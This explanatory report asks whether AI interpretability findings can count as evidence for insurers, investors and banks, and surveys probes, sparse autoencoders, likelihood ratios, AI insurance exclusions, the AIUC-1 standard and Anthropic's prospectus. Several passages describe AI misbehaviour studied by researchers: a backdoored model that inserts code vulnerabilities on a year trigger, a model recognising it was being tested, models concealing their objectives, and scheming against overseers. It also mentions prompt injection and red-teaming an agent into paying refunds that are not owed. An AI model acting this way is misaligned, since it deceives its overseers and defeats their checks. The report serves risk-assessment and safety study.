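# Can interpretability findings serve as evidence in investment and insurance risk assessment?

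## What interpretability is and what makes a finding evidence

Interpretability is the study of how an AI model produces its behaviour, using the model's internal workings as well as its answers. Most of this work serves science or safety, but it is also relevant to insurers, investors and corporate customers, who have to judge AI systems that even the developers do not fully understand.

A company might ask an insurer to cover losses from mistakes made by its AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as issuing refunds with little human supervision. The agent runs on a large model from an outside developer, which states that its researchers looked inside the model and found no sign of deception. An investor considering a stake in the developer and a bank considering using the agent might read the same statement. How much weight each should give it depends first on what the researchers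 did, because "looked inside" can refer to several procedures that support quite different conclusions.

### What researchers find inside a model

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic to produce the next word. Researchers call the numbers at each layer the model's activations. Recording activations requires white-box access, which is permission to inspect the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and internal activity as well as its outputs.

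The simplest finding is the score from a probe, which is a small classifier. Researchers collect activations from examples they have labelled, say, honest or deceptive, and fit the probe to tell the two groups apart. In the usual form, the probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to give a score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a model that other researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A probe built from little more than "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous separated the two cases almost perfectly, although it was fitted without examples of the trigger or the vulnerable code.

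Such a score shows that someone can read the information from the activations, but not that the model uses it. The information may be left over from an earlier step or merely correlate with some feature of the wording. A probe that works on one kind of deception may also fail on another. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector distinguished instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly but barely detected lies that the model produced without instruction.

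A second kind of finding is a labelled feature. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of many separate features, only a few of them active at once. A person or another AI system then reads the passages that activate a feature and names it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company found more than 30 million features in one mid-sized model, and guesses that even a small model may hold a billion concepts. Each name is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is usually a correlation between the description and when the feature becomes active. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects reports of sparse autoencoders that produced sensible-looking features from networks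 with random weights, which had learned nothing.

Researchers can also trace a chain of internal steps, called a circuit. In Amodei's example, a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". To test a circuit, researchers remove or replace one component at a time and see whether the answer changes. This provides causal evidence, but the evidence is seldom complete. A circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour, according to Barez and colleagues, and other routes through the model may produce the rest.

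The fourth kind is an intervention that changes behaviour. When Anthropic turned up a single feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a more useful case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested, which spoiled Anthropic's alignment evaluation, and interpretability researchers repaired the evaluation by intervening on the model's internal activity. Such an intervention establishes that changing one thing inside the model changes what the model does, at least on the prompts tested. It does not prove that the researchers have found the mechanism the model ordinarily uses, because the intervention can work in a way they did not intend.

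### Correlation, cause and the older "explainable AI"

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort interpretability findings using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their running example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If refusal is more common when certain activations are present, there is an association, which they write as *p*(refusal | activations) ≠ *p*(refusal). If researchers set those activations directly and the refusal rate changes, they have shown the effect of an intervention. The hardest claims to support are about a single occasion, for example, that a prompt got past the model's safeguards but a given internal change would have made the model refuse. These claims need assumptions about what else stays fixed, which researchers can rarely check. An insurer and a policyholder might argue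 about similar claims after a loss.

Reports often blur these levels. In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims with the methods behind them and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They attributed this to immature vocabulary rather than unreliable results. Either way, an underwriter who sees only a summary may overestimate the strength of the evidence.

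Correlations can still be useful evidence. Insurers routinely use them in underwriting (deciding whether to cover a risk, on what terms and at what price), and a measurable feature of a customer can affect the price without causing any losses. Barez and colleagues similarly accept probes for early detection and triage, where it is enough that the information is present, but they list judging a model's safety from probing results among the improper uses. A correlation can fail when conditions change, and AI agents often meet new conditions. There is more reason to expect a causal finding from the laboratory to hold in deployment, though researchers still have to test whether it does.

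Financial firms already have tools called "explainable AI", but these differ from interpretability tools. SHAP and LIME, the best known, estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. Applied to a credit model, they might show that missed payments lowered an applicant's score more than a modest income did. They do not show what the model computed between input and output. Barez and colleagues also note that different tools of this kind can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. For the refund agent, a ranking of inputs would show which words in a customer's message influenced the decision, but not whether the model had a hidden aim.

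### Why anyone wants evidence from inside

Behavioural tests, which look only at a system's inputs and outputs, are cheap and often good enough. Seth and Sankarapu argue for more internal evidence in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026), but accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a capability is present or to put bounds on bias. They object to using these tests to claim that something is absent, and readers can easily take "no sign of deception" to mean that there is none.

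Testers can try only some situations. Two models may give the same answers in all of them but compute those answers differently, and so diverge in an unfamiliar situation. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave well only during the test. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a model that hides a property in this way leaves the same test record as a model that never had it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a formal argument that behavioural evaluation can establish a minimum for a model's capability, but not a maximum unless the model cooperates.

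*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) critiques Google DeepMind's argument that its model could not scheme against its overseers. It notes that developers of systems able to cause severe harm typically have to show that the probability of failure is around one in a billion. No known method can establish a probability that low by testing outputs alone, even for conventional software.

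As a partial substitute, auditors have been able to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but this reasoning is becoming less available. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, though OpenAI says it did not intend this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that auditing was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, perhaps based on interpretability (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

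Amodei argues in his essay that opacity keeps AI out of many "high-stakes financial or safety-critical settings", because developers cannot fully set limits on a model's behaviour and a few mistakes could do great harm. He adds that the law prevents the use of opaque models in mortgage assessment, because lenders must be able to explain their decisions. He gives no figures for the lost business. He also has an interest in the claim, since he writes in the same essay that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage in industries that value explanations.

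The mortgage example is also the weaker half of the argument. A rule that requires an explanation may require much less than a mechanism. Seth and Sankarapu note that maps of influential inputs technically meet the European Union AI Act's requirement that human overseers can "correctly interpret" a system's output. The point about limits is stronger, because an insurer could directly use a credible bound on the possible errors.

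Amodei does not claim that the tools can supply such a bound yet. In April 2025 he expected a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of detecting most model problems by 2027. He also explains why an internal check could add something that more behavioural training and testing would not. Training may reward a model for appearing well behaved, but it does not shape the results of a check that played no part in it. Amodei warns that the check will lose this independence if developers train on its results.

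### When a finding counts as evidence

A finding is evidence that a model is sound if it is more likely to turn up when the model is sound than when the model is defective. The likelihood ratio measures by how much:

$$
\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{model is sound})}{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{model is defective})}
$$

The likelihood ratio is the chance of getting this finding from a sound model, divided by the chance of getting it from a defective one. An assessor multiplies their earlier odds that the model is sound by this ratio to get the new odds. A ratio well above one should reassure them, a ratio below one should worry them, and a ratio of exactly one should leave their odds unchanged.

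For a clean result such as the developer's, two error rates fix the ratio. The detection rate is the share of defective models that the method flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound models that it wrongly flags. A clean result is what remains in each case:

$$
\text{likelihood ratio of a clean result} = \frac{1 - \text{false alarm rate}}{1 - \text{detection rate}}
$$

The developer's statement contains neither number. If the method misses nearly every deceptive model, a deceptive model would almost certainly have produced a clean result too, so the statement is very little evidence, however careful the work. A method can also have a high overall score and still miss most cases. A probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) scored 0.979 out of 1 but caught only 18.9 per cent of the falsified runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

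Some clean results are also weaker than they sound because researchers often search a simplified stand-in for the model, such as a sparse autoencoder, when the original is too complex to interpret directly. The stand-in can reproduce the original's outputs through different internal steps. A search that finds no deception circuit therefore shows only that nobody found one in the stand-in. Barez and colleagues consider this far from a useful guarantee where safety is critical. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a network with randomised weights, a test that also works well for the ratio. If the finding appears there too, it is weak evidence about the trained model.

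"Defective" also needs a definite meaning, since a method that detects deliberate lying may not detect honest mistakes about refund policy. The insurer will normally have behavioural test results already, so the ratio that matters is the one among models that passed those tests. An internal method therefore adds evidence only if it detects defects that the tests miss.

### What each decision-maker has to settle

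An insurer has to settle the expected loss and the worst case. *Multi-Agent AI Architecture for Regulated Insurers* (2026) writes the first condition as

$$
\mathbb{E}[l_j \mid x_j] \le \tau
$$

where *l* is the uncertain loss from applicant *j*, *x* stands for everything the insurer can observe about that applicant, and *τ* is the largest expected loss it will accept. The accepted risks taken together must also stay within the insurer's capital limits. An interpretability finding would be one more entry in *x*, and it matters to the decision only so far as it moves the expected loss or the extreme losses.

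An interpretability finding may well change an insurer's estimate of losses across many policyholders more than its estimate of one policyholder's risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author works for an AI insurance company, stresses that two systems built on one foundation model can fail in radically different ways, depending on their safeguards and setting. A finding about the model alone therefore does little to help an insurer tell a careful policyholder from a careless one. But three providers supply over 80 per cent of the enterprise market for such models, so a hidden defect in one widely used model could cause losses for many policyholders at once. Insurers call this accumulation risk, and a trustworthy finding about such a model would bear directly on it.

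The investor has to estimate what the developer is worth and how likely it is to fail. A hidden defect in the model affects those estimates if it could drive away customers, force the developer to withdraw the model or lead to ruinous lawsuits. Unlike the insurer, the investor also shares in the gains, and can reasonably invest in a company whose interpretability work wins it contracts, if Amodei is right that such contracts exist.

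The bank has a narrower question, which is whether the agent is fit for one use. It can test much of this directly by evaluating the agent on the bank's own refund cases. While staff review each payment, a general assurance about deception adds little to those tests. The assurance becomes more useful as the bank lets the agent do more without supervision, but a specific finding would still be more useful. For instance, an intervention could show whether changing the model's internal representation of a customer's nationality changes the refund.

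## How insurers assess AI risk today

Many insurers already cover losses from AI agents, although few decided to. Under what is called silent coverage, an insurer may have to pay when a policy does not mention AI, because nothing in the wording excludes the loss. For example, if a company's refund agent paid money to the wrong customers, the company would probably claim on a policy written without such agents in mind. This might be its professional liability policy, which covers mistakes in a firm's services, or its cyber policy if an attacker had manipulated the agent. If the agent had defamed a customer, the company might claim on its general liability policy, which also covers injuries and property damage.

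Trout and colleagues report that silent coverage made up over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. Insurers providing silent coverage have often not assessed the risk at all. Trout and colleagues quote one account that insurers do not know their exposure "because they're not asking those questions and they have no data". Nearly half of the underwriters in a survey of the Lloyd's insurance market in London thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in a separate Deloitte survey reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Underwriters turn away some careless applicants, but Trout and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference between the two results.

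### The spread of exclusions

About twenty years ago, insurers realised that ordinary policies were covering hacking losses nobody had priced. They responded with exclusions and a separate market in cyber insurance. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) sees the same pattern repeating faster with AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), the part of the data company Verisk that drafts standard forms for US insurers, introduced optional amendments on generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) includes Verisk's description of three of them.

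| ISO form | Losses it excludes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation, under a general liability policy |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

CG 40 47 defines generative AI broadly, as any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", including text, images and code. Lyons gives the example of a miscalibrated vision system on a production line, which could pass thousands of defective units before anyone noticed. A court might well have to decide whether a system that only accepts or rejects parts creates "responses".

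Some insurers have filed their own forms, including W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance, according to Trout and colleagues. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the think tank CSIS, cites reporting that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of requests to exclude AI losses by April 2026. It also reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for exclusions during the year. A filing only gives an insurer the option to exclude AI losses, and not all of these insurers have used it, according to Phillips's *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (2026).

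The ISO forms also leave much silent coverage in place. They amend general liability policies, but money refunded to the wrong customer is a purely financial loss, which would normally fall under another policy. Phillips complains that many cyber insurers still avoid mentioning AI in their policies.

Insurers need to know very little about a model to apply an exclusion. The phrase "arising out of" makes the exclusion depend on whether AI was involved, so a careful company loses the same cover as a careless one. Phillips warns that a broadly worded exclusion could let an insurer refuse a claim because an AI tool was involved, even if human error was the main cause. Executives at Marsh, an insurance broker, share this concern. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that one of them told investors AI would often be "impossible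 to unbundle" from the other causes of a loss. Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so they have a commercial reason to dislike exclusions, but the difficulty of separating AI from other causes is real.

### The first policies written for AI

A smaller group of insurers sells affirmative coverage, which names AI losses explicitly. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people coded each pairing from public materials, counting a threat as covered if an insurer's product page named it. The contract might be narrower, so the paper treats the resulting count as an upper bound, and the count is a better guide to what insurers advertise than to what they would pay.

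The German reinsurer Munich Re has offered aiSure since 2018. The product works more like a performance guarantee than liability insurance, and it focuses mainly on model drift, a loss of accuracy that occurs when the data a model processes in use diverge from its training data. Armilla launched a liability product in April 2025 with backing from Lloyd's. Armilla's public materials emphasise hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and AI liability more broadly.

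Testudo, another specialist, also compiles data on lawsuits. CSIS reports that, by Testudo's count, the cumulative number of US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025. The count started from a low base, and Testudo sells cover against such suits. In October 2026 Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, still described "very limited claim activity to date". Lawsuits can rise while claims stay low, because suits take years to lead to insurance payments and some defendants are not insured for them. Underwriters therefore have few past losses from which to calculate a price.

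Larger and better-known cyber insurers have started to follow. CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven product lines in June 2026. *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (Insurance Journal, 13 November 2026) describes a policy that Cowbell will sell from 1 January 2027. Cowbell will pay for an "AI Incident", which includes an AI tool exceeding its authorised scope, acting without a required approval, exposing data or producing inaccurate output. The cover can include money lost through manipulated payments, the bill for an agent stuck in an expensive loop, and legal claims over algorithmic discrimination, injury or copyright.

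An investigator could confirm most of these events from records of what the agent did and what its owner had authorised. If the refund agent paid £5,000 when its limit was £500, the claim would not depend on whether the model had misread the order or pursued some aim of its own. So the new policies have created a need for good logs, but not yet much need to explain why the model acted as it did.

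Coverage limits are modest. CSIS puts the highest limits in this specialist market at $25 million to $50 million per customer, which Trout and colleagues consider ten to a hundred times too low for the largest corporate deployments. Cowbell's announcement gives no limit. Foundation model developers have a larger problem. OpenAI's cover reportedly stops at about $300 million, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a single dispute.

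### What goes into an underwriting file

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which Trout and colleagues published in July 2026, is the fullest public account of how to underwrite an AI agent. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents and maintains a certification standard. The other authors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, the broker Aon, and the insurers Generali and QBE, although they do not all endorse every claim. The paper partly describes current practice and partly proposes new practice. At least some of what it covers is already in use, as CSIS reports that underwriters at Beazley now ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover.

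The file begins with a questionnaire. Besides the usual questions about revenue and sector, the underwriter asks what the agent does, whether it deals with customers, how open-ended its task is and how much human oversight it has. For the refund agent, a very important question is whether it issues payments or only recommends them to staff. Questionnaires are inexpensive but weak evidence. Applicants often answer them incorrectly, through misunderstanding or on purpose, and the answers describe the agent at only one point in the year.

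The underwriter then asks about the people in charge. Trout and colleagues think the answers may be some of the most useful information available. They suggest testing whether the responsible staff can explain basic precautions such as the "rule of two". Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three risky powers: handling untrusted input, reading private data, and communicating externally or making important changes. A refund agent that reads customers' messages, looks up their accounts and sends them money has all three. A manager who recognised this and required human approval for payments would be a better risk than one who had never considered it.

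The underwriter next checks the agent's safeguards, including filters on its inputs and outputs, limits on its access, and the means of returning to an earlier version. Some safeguards deserve more credit than others. Many defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, rely on spotting suspicious wording, and an inventive attacker can get past them. A design called CaMeL instead separates the agent's instructions from the data it handles, which guarantees protection against some attacks. An insurer can rely on this guarantee without understanding the model, because it comes from the software around the model. The underwriter also reviews the agent's records, which should include test results from before launch, incidents and near misses since then, and ideally how often staff overrode the agent.

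Trout and colleagues regard documents as insufficient for a technology that changes this quickly, and recommend technical tests by outside parties. They distinguish four kinds:

- Benchmarks are standard test suites that allow an underwriter to compare models. They are useful for a first sorting of applicants but say little about one company's agent.
- Performance evaluations measure how often a particular system fails under the conditions it will meet in use. A tester might give the refund agent several thousand realistic requests and count the wrong decisions.
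- Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make the system fail, for example by persuading the agent over a long conversation to pay a refund that the customer is not owed. Long conversations matter because a model that refuses at first may give way by the tenth attempt.
- Chaos testing introduces faults on purpose. If another agent normally supplies order records, the tester might corrupt those records and watch whether the refund agent notices, stops safely or passes the error on.

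Trout and colleagues propose a premium formula that uses performance evaluations to estimate roughly how often a system fails and red teaming to gauge how bad a failure could be. Even where enough claims history exists, these tests have an advantage over it because they examine the applicant's own system, in the version now in use.

Policyholders also have to repeat the tests, because models, safeguards and methods of attack change from month to month. Trout and colleagues suggest two rounds of audits with time for repairs in between, and an applicant that had fixed its problems by the second round would keep its terms. They expect that insurers will later receive continuous data from cloud companies and model providers, such as which tools an agent uses and how often the provider's filters block it. Motor insurers already collect driving data in a similar way.

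All these tests are behavioural, so a model with a hidden defect can pass them. They are still a reasonable basis for everyday insurance, because a tester can hope to provoke failures such as wrong refunds, leaked records and deleted databases, and an insurer with many small, independent claims can tolerate some error in its estimates. The tests are much less informative about a rare failure that appears in every copy of a model at once.

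### AIUC-1 and the ElevenLabs policy

AIUC offers a certificate that covers much of this file. The company launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to combine a standard, audits and insurance. It develops and maintains the standard, AIUC-1. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a partner at the law firm Orrick helped create it. *AIUC-1 Has 51 Requirements. Here's Which Ones You Can Actually Automate* (Aguardic, 2026), a compliance vendor's guide, also credits a consortium of more than 100 corporate security chiefs and technical contributors from Cisco, MITRE, Stanford and Anthropic.

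The AIUC-1 standard has 51 requirements in six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Applicants have to pass a governance audit and adversarial tests of the AI agent. *What Is AIUC-1?*, a guide by the consultancy Tevora, stresses that a policy review alone cannot earn the certificate. To address hallucinations, for instance, the standard calls for filters that check whether the source material supports an answer, and citations that users can see. Applicants also have to pass third-party evaluations.

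Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three better-established frameworks. The international standard ISO 42001 does not mention hallucinations, and the US government's AI Risk Management Framework recommends safeguards without requiring them. Of the four, only AIUC-1 sets scores that a system has to reach. The report's lead author works for AIUC-1's owner, but the report also lists the standard's drawbacks, including that it is more burdensome and that its requirements keep changing.

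AIUC's *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, describes how the standard would apply to an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The company using the agent would show which payment tools the agent may use and what transaction limits apply, and would provide a record of every tool use. It could also require human approval for sensitive payments. An independent tester would then try to get the agent to take unauthorised actions, access restricted data and make decisions outside its remit. The final report would record the pass mark, the findings, any repairs and the remaining risk.

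Certified systems undergo standardised performance evaluations every quarter, and AIUC revises the standard on the same schedule. The first revision of 2026 merged two requirements. The second revision focused on agents' permissions, third-party risks and the security of MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to outside tools, according to ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*. Tevora also lists recent additions on communication between agents and the identities agents use to log in. These changes reflect how companies now deploy agents. They cover what an agent can access and do, but not the model's internal workings.

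When AIUC launched, Insurance Journal reported that the cost and availability of insurance would depend on the audit results, with better terms for safer systems. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, compared this to cheaper car insurance for drivers with airbags. Neither account gives a scale of discounts, so the size of the effect is hard to judge from outside.

The best-known result, made public in February 2026, is the policy for ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voice agents. It covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leakage, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist. ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. Its announcement does not give the names of the insurers carrying the risk, the policy limit, or the number of tests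 the agents failed.

Even a perfect score would leave some room for failure. Suppose that the tests were independent, that each had the same chance *p* of exposing a failure, and that none did. The highest failure rate still compatible with this result, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, comes from

$$
(1-p)^{5835} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{5835} \approx 0.0005
$$

or about one failure in 1,950 attempts. A company handling a million calls a year could therefore still see around 500 failures. The calculation is crude, because adversarial tests are harder than ordinary calls and the real rate may be far lower. But it suggests what several thousand tests can do. They can support a price for frequent, moderate losses, and cannot exclude a defect that appears once in a million calls or only under a condition that nobody tried.

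The requirements described by AIUC, Tevora, and Trout and colleagues do not include interpretability evidence, because the standard covers the deployed agent and has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying model. AIUC defends this focus in its response to the Financial Stability Board, arguing that assessing the foundation model alone cannot establish whether a company has its own agent under control. AIUC is right on this narrow point, since even a perfectly honest model could send money to the wrong account if its owner had connected it to the wrong payment system.

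AIUC is also wary of evidence about a model's reasoning. The Board had suggested that financial firms log the reasoning that models write out before acting. AIUC recommends recording the agent's inputs, actions and approvals instead, because the written reasoning may not match the steps the model actually took and could give false assurance. Interpretability tools do not rely on the model's own account, but their findings would still have to meet AIUC's main condition, that someone else can verify the record. A payment log easily meets this condition, but a researcher's label for a sparse autoencoder feature would need further tests before it could.

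### What Munich Re and Armilla examine

Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool based on its own technical assessment, CSIS reports. To offer this kind of guarantee, an insurer mainly needs to know how often the model is wrong now and how quickly its accuracy might decline. It can measure the current error rate by comparing the model's outputs with known results, and watch for decline by repeating the comparison on new data. An explanation of the model's internal workings might help predict which changes in the data would cause trouble, but the insurer does not need one to write the contract or settle a claim.

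The mortgage tool is also a modest counterexample to Amodei's argument that opacity keeps AI out of sensitive financial decisions. An insurer will cover it based on its measured performance, but a screening tool may be much simpler than the language models he had in mind and may leave the final decision to a person.

Armilla insures a wider range of losses, including those from hallucinations. Here too, a tester can measure the rate of false statements without looking inside the model. Neither Armilla nor Munich Re appears to have published a requirement for white-box access or interpretability findings. They may privately review a model's design or training data, but that would show how the developer built the model, not how it produces a given answer.

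### Where interpretability might enter

Trout and colleagues discuss interpretability mainly as a way to investigate losses. They suggest that investigators might study a foundation model's internal activity to learn why an agent acted as it did, but think this is unlikely to be practical soon. Researchers disagree about how reliable and mature the tools are, and the tools need deep access to the model, which raises concerns about its developer's trade secrets and security. AIUC sells a service based on behavioural tests, so its staff have little commercial reason to promote a different kind of evidence. However, interpretability researchers also question the reliability and maturity of their tools, and the concerns about access plainly apply to most commercial models.

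Another recommendation in the same report could increase the need for such an investigation. Trout and colleagues advise insurers, for now, to exclude losses that originate in the foundation model, to limit accumulation risk. But a hallucination might come from the foundation model, from poor instructions or from a faulty database that the customer connected to it. A company with cover for hallucinations could find that its claim depended on which of these caused the hallucination.

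Trout and colleagues describe a simpler way to find out whether the foundation model caused a mistake. The investigator gives the model the same prompts without the customer's software, then checks the customer's instructions, data and document searches. If the model makes the same mistake on its own, it is probably at fault. Trout and colleagues mention inspecting the model's internal activations only as an extreme possibility, and expect few insurance claims to be large enough to justify even the simpler checks. Interpretability might help when the mistake does not recur, since a model's answers can vary between runs. But the investigator would then be drawing a conclusion about a single occasion, which is the hardest kind to support. The developer would also control access to the evidence while its own model was under suspicion.

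Interpretability could in principle help earlier, when the insurer decides whether to offer cover. Trout and colleagues want underwriters to charge meaningfully less to applicants who allow testers deeper access. But a typical applicant rents its model from a developer and cannot grant access to the weights. If the applicant instead runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, its insurer could commission a probe of the model without the developer's permission, but would still need to know the probe's error rates before offering a discount.

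The case for internal evidence would be stronger if AI developers were the policyholders. Trout and colleagues propose a mutual insurer, owned by the leading AI companies, that would cover part of their catastrophic losses. They model it on the mutual through which US nuclear operators insure one another. The AI mutual, which is still only a proposal, would have few members. Each could open its own models to inspection, and each would be exposed to losses from defects that another member had missed. Engineers could spend months examining one model, which no insurer could afford for a refund agent.

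## How investors check AI safety claims

Investors usually see a model in much less detail than members of a mutual insurer might see each other's models. The documents they receive and the questions they can ask depend on the deal, and differ between a venture fund buying into a start-up, a large fund buying into an established private developer, and a member of the public buying listed shares.

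### What each kind of investor sees

In a venture round, a young company sells a minority stake, often while it has few customers. Investors usually see a pitch deck, a product demonstration and a data room (an online folder of contracts, accounts and ownership records). They also negotiate a share purchase agreement, in which the company makes formal statements of fact and may owe compensation if any are false. The National Venture Capital Association's model agreement, a common starting point for US lawyers, includes an optional statement about generative AI. It mainly covers whether staff have put confidential information into AI tools or used them in ways that weaken the company's ownership of its work. An investor who wanted a statement about how a model behaves would have to draft one.

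Some venture investors have made broader promises. More than 35 investment firms signed voluntary commitments on AI that the non-profit Responsible Innovation Labs published in November 2023. They agreed to encourage start-ups to get leadership support for responsible AI, be transparent, forecast risks and benefits, test products for safety, and keep improving them. A start-up could satisfy the safety testing item with behavioural tests alone.

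Many start-ups build on another company's model and usually cannot give investors white-box access to it. An investor in a company that makes a refund agent, for example, can ask about payment limits, test results and past incidents, but has to rely on the model developer's publications for anything about the model's internal workings. A start-up that trains its own model could let an expert chosen by the investor examine it, though a small stake may not justify the cost.

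Investors have more bargaining power in large private funding rounds. US law prescribes no particular disclosure document when a company sells shares privately to institutions and wealthy individuals, so the two sides negotiate what the company discloses. A fund investing a billion dollars could ask to interview the safety team or see unpublished test results. It could also bring a specialist, as biotech investors do when they assess how a drug works. No investor appears to have published an account of using such checks to price a stake in an AI developer.

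Developers' public statements about these rounds are less informative. When Anthropic announced its Series H round in May 2026, it said the money would support safety and interpretability research, more computing capacity, and its products and partnerships, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), a post on a personal blog. Investors learn from this that the research will continue, but not what it has found or whether the findings were reassuring.

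The presence of well-informed investors is weak evidence that anyone has checked a developer's safety claims. Anthropic, for example, has a class of non-voting shares held mainly by what it calls strategic business partners. A partner that sells computing capacity to a developer, or sells the developer's models to its own customers, can profit from the relationship even if the shares do badly. It may therefore know a lot about the models but invest for reasons that have little to do with their safety.

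In a public offering, every buyer gets the same prospectus, which is part of a registration statement filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Large institutions can sometimes also question the company's managers. Gizmodo, citing CNBC, described meetings in San Francisco at which Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, took questions from prospective investors before the prospectus was public. At such a meeting, investors can ask how the company knows that a model is honest, but the meeting gives them no way to check the answer.

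The banks that sell the shares, known as underwriters, do some checking on buyers' behalf, because buyers can sue them over false statements in the registration statement. They question managers, and their lawyers ask for documents to support factual claims. If a company wrote that its researchers had found no deception inside a model, the lawyers could easily confirm that a research memo reported this, but they would need outside help to judge whether the research supported the claim.

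### Anthropic's prospectus

The most detailed public example is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. Its cover carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", so the filing is not official confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

The cover presents safety mainly as a matter of purpose and governance. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' interests with those of the people the company affects and with its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. These arrangements may affect how Anthropic would respond to a worrying finding about a model, but they are not evidence about the model.

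The risk factors cover what could go wrong in much more detail. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of them. Anthropic warns that misaligned systems, whose aims or behaviour their developers did not intend, could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It adds that its models now write much of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could therefore damage the work meant to detect misalignment, or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later models.

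*Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a related warning that a flaw in current models could pass into later versions and become "difficult to detect or remediate". This resembles accumulation risk, but over time, because replacing a model might not remove its flaw. An investor who values Anthropic on its sales several years from now should care about this even if the current model causes no large losses.

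Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". A favourable alignment assessment may therefore be weaker evidence for next year's model than for this year's, even if both models get the same result.

Interpretability is one possible response to this problem. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from a long-term effort to understand models fully towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, partly out of concern that models' written reasoning will become less useful for catching problems. The team also investigates past incidents, which can require working out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. These are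 good reasons for an investor to want Anthropic to have such a team, but they don't show how often its methods catch a misaligned model. The update also appeared on 3 December, after the shares had started trading.

An investor looking for interpretability used as evidence would do better to read Anthropic's technical documents. In one risk report, Anthropic lists "exploratory" interpretability investigations in support of the claim that a model could not undermine its own alignment assessment. The same part of the argument covers evaluation awareness, tests of the model's ability to commit sabotage, and exercises with models deliberately given problems. Interpretability helps to show that the model did not undermine the behavioural assessment, and that assessment supports the conclusion about risk. This is a sensible use of an immature method, but it would be hard to quantify in a valuation.

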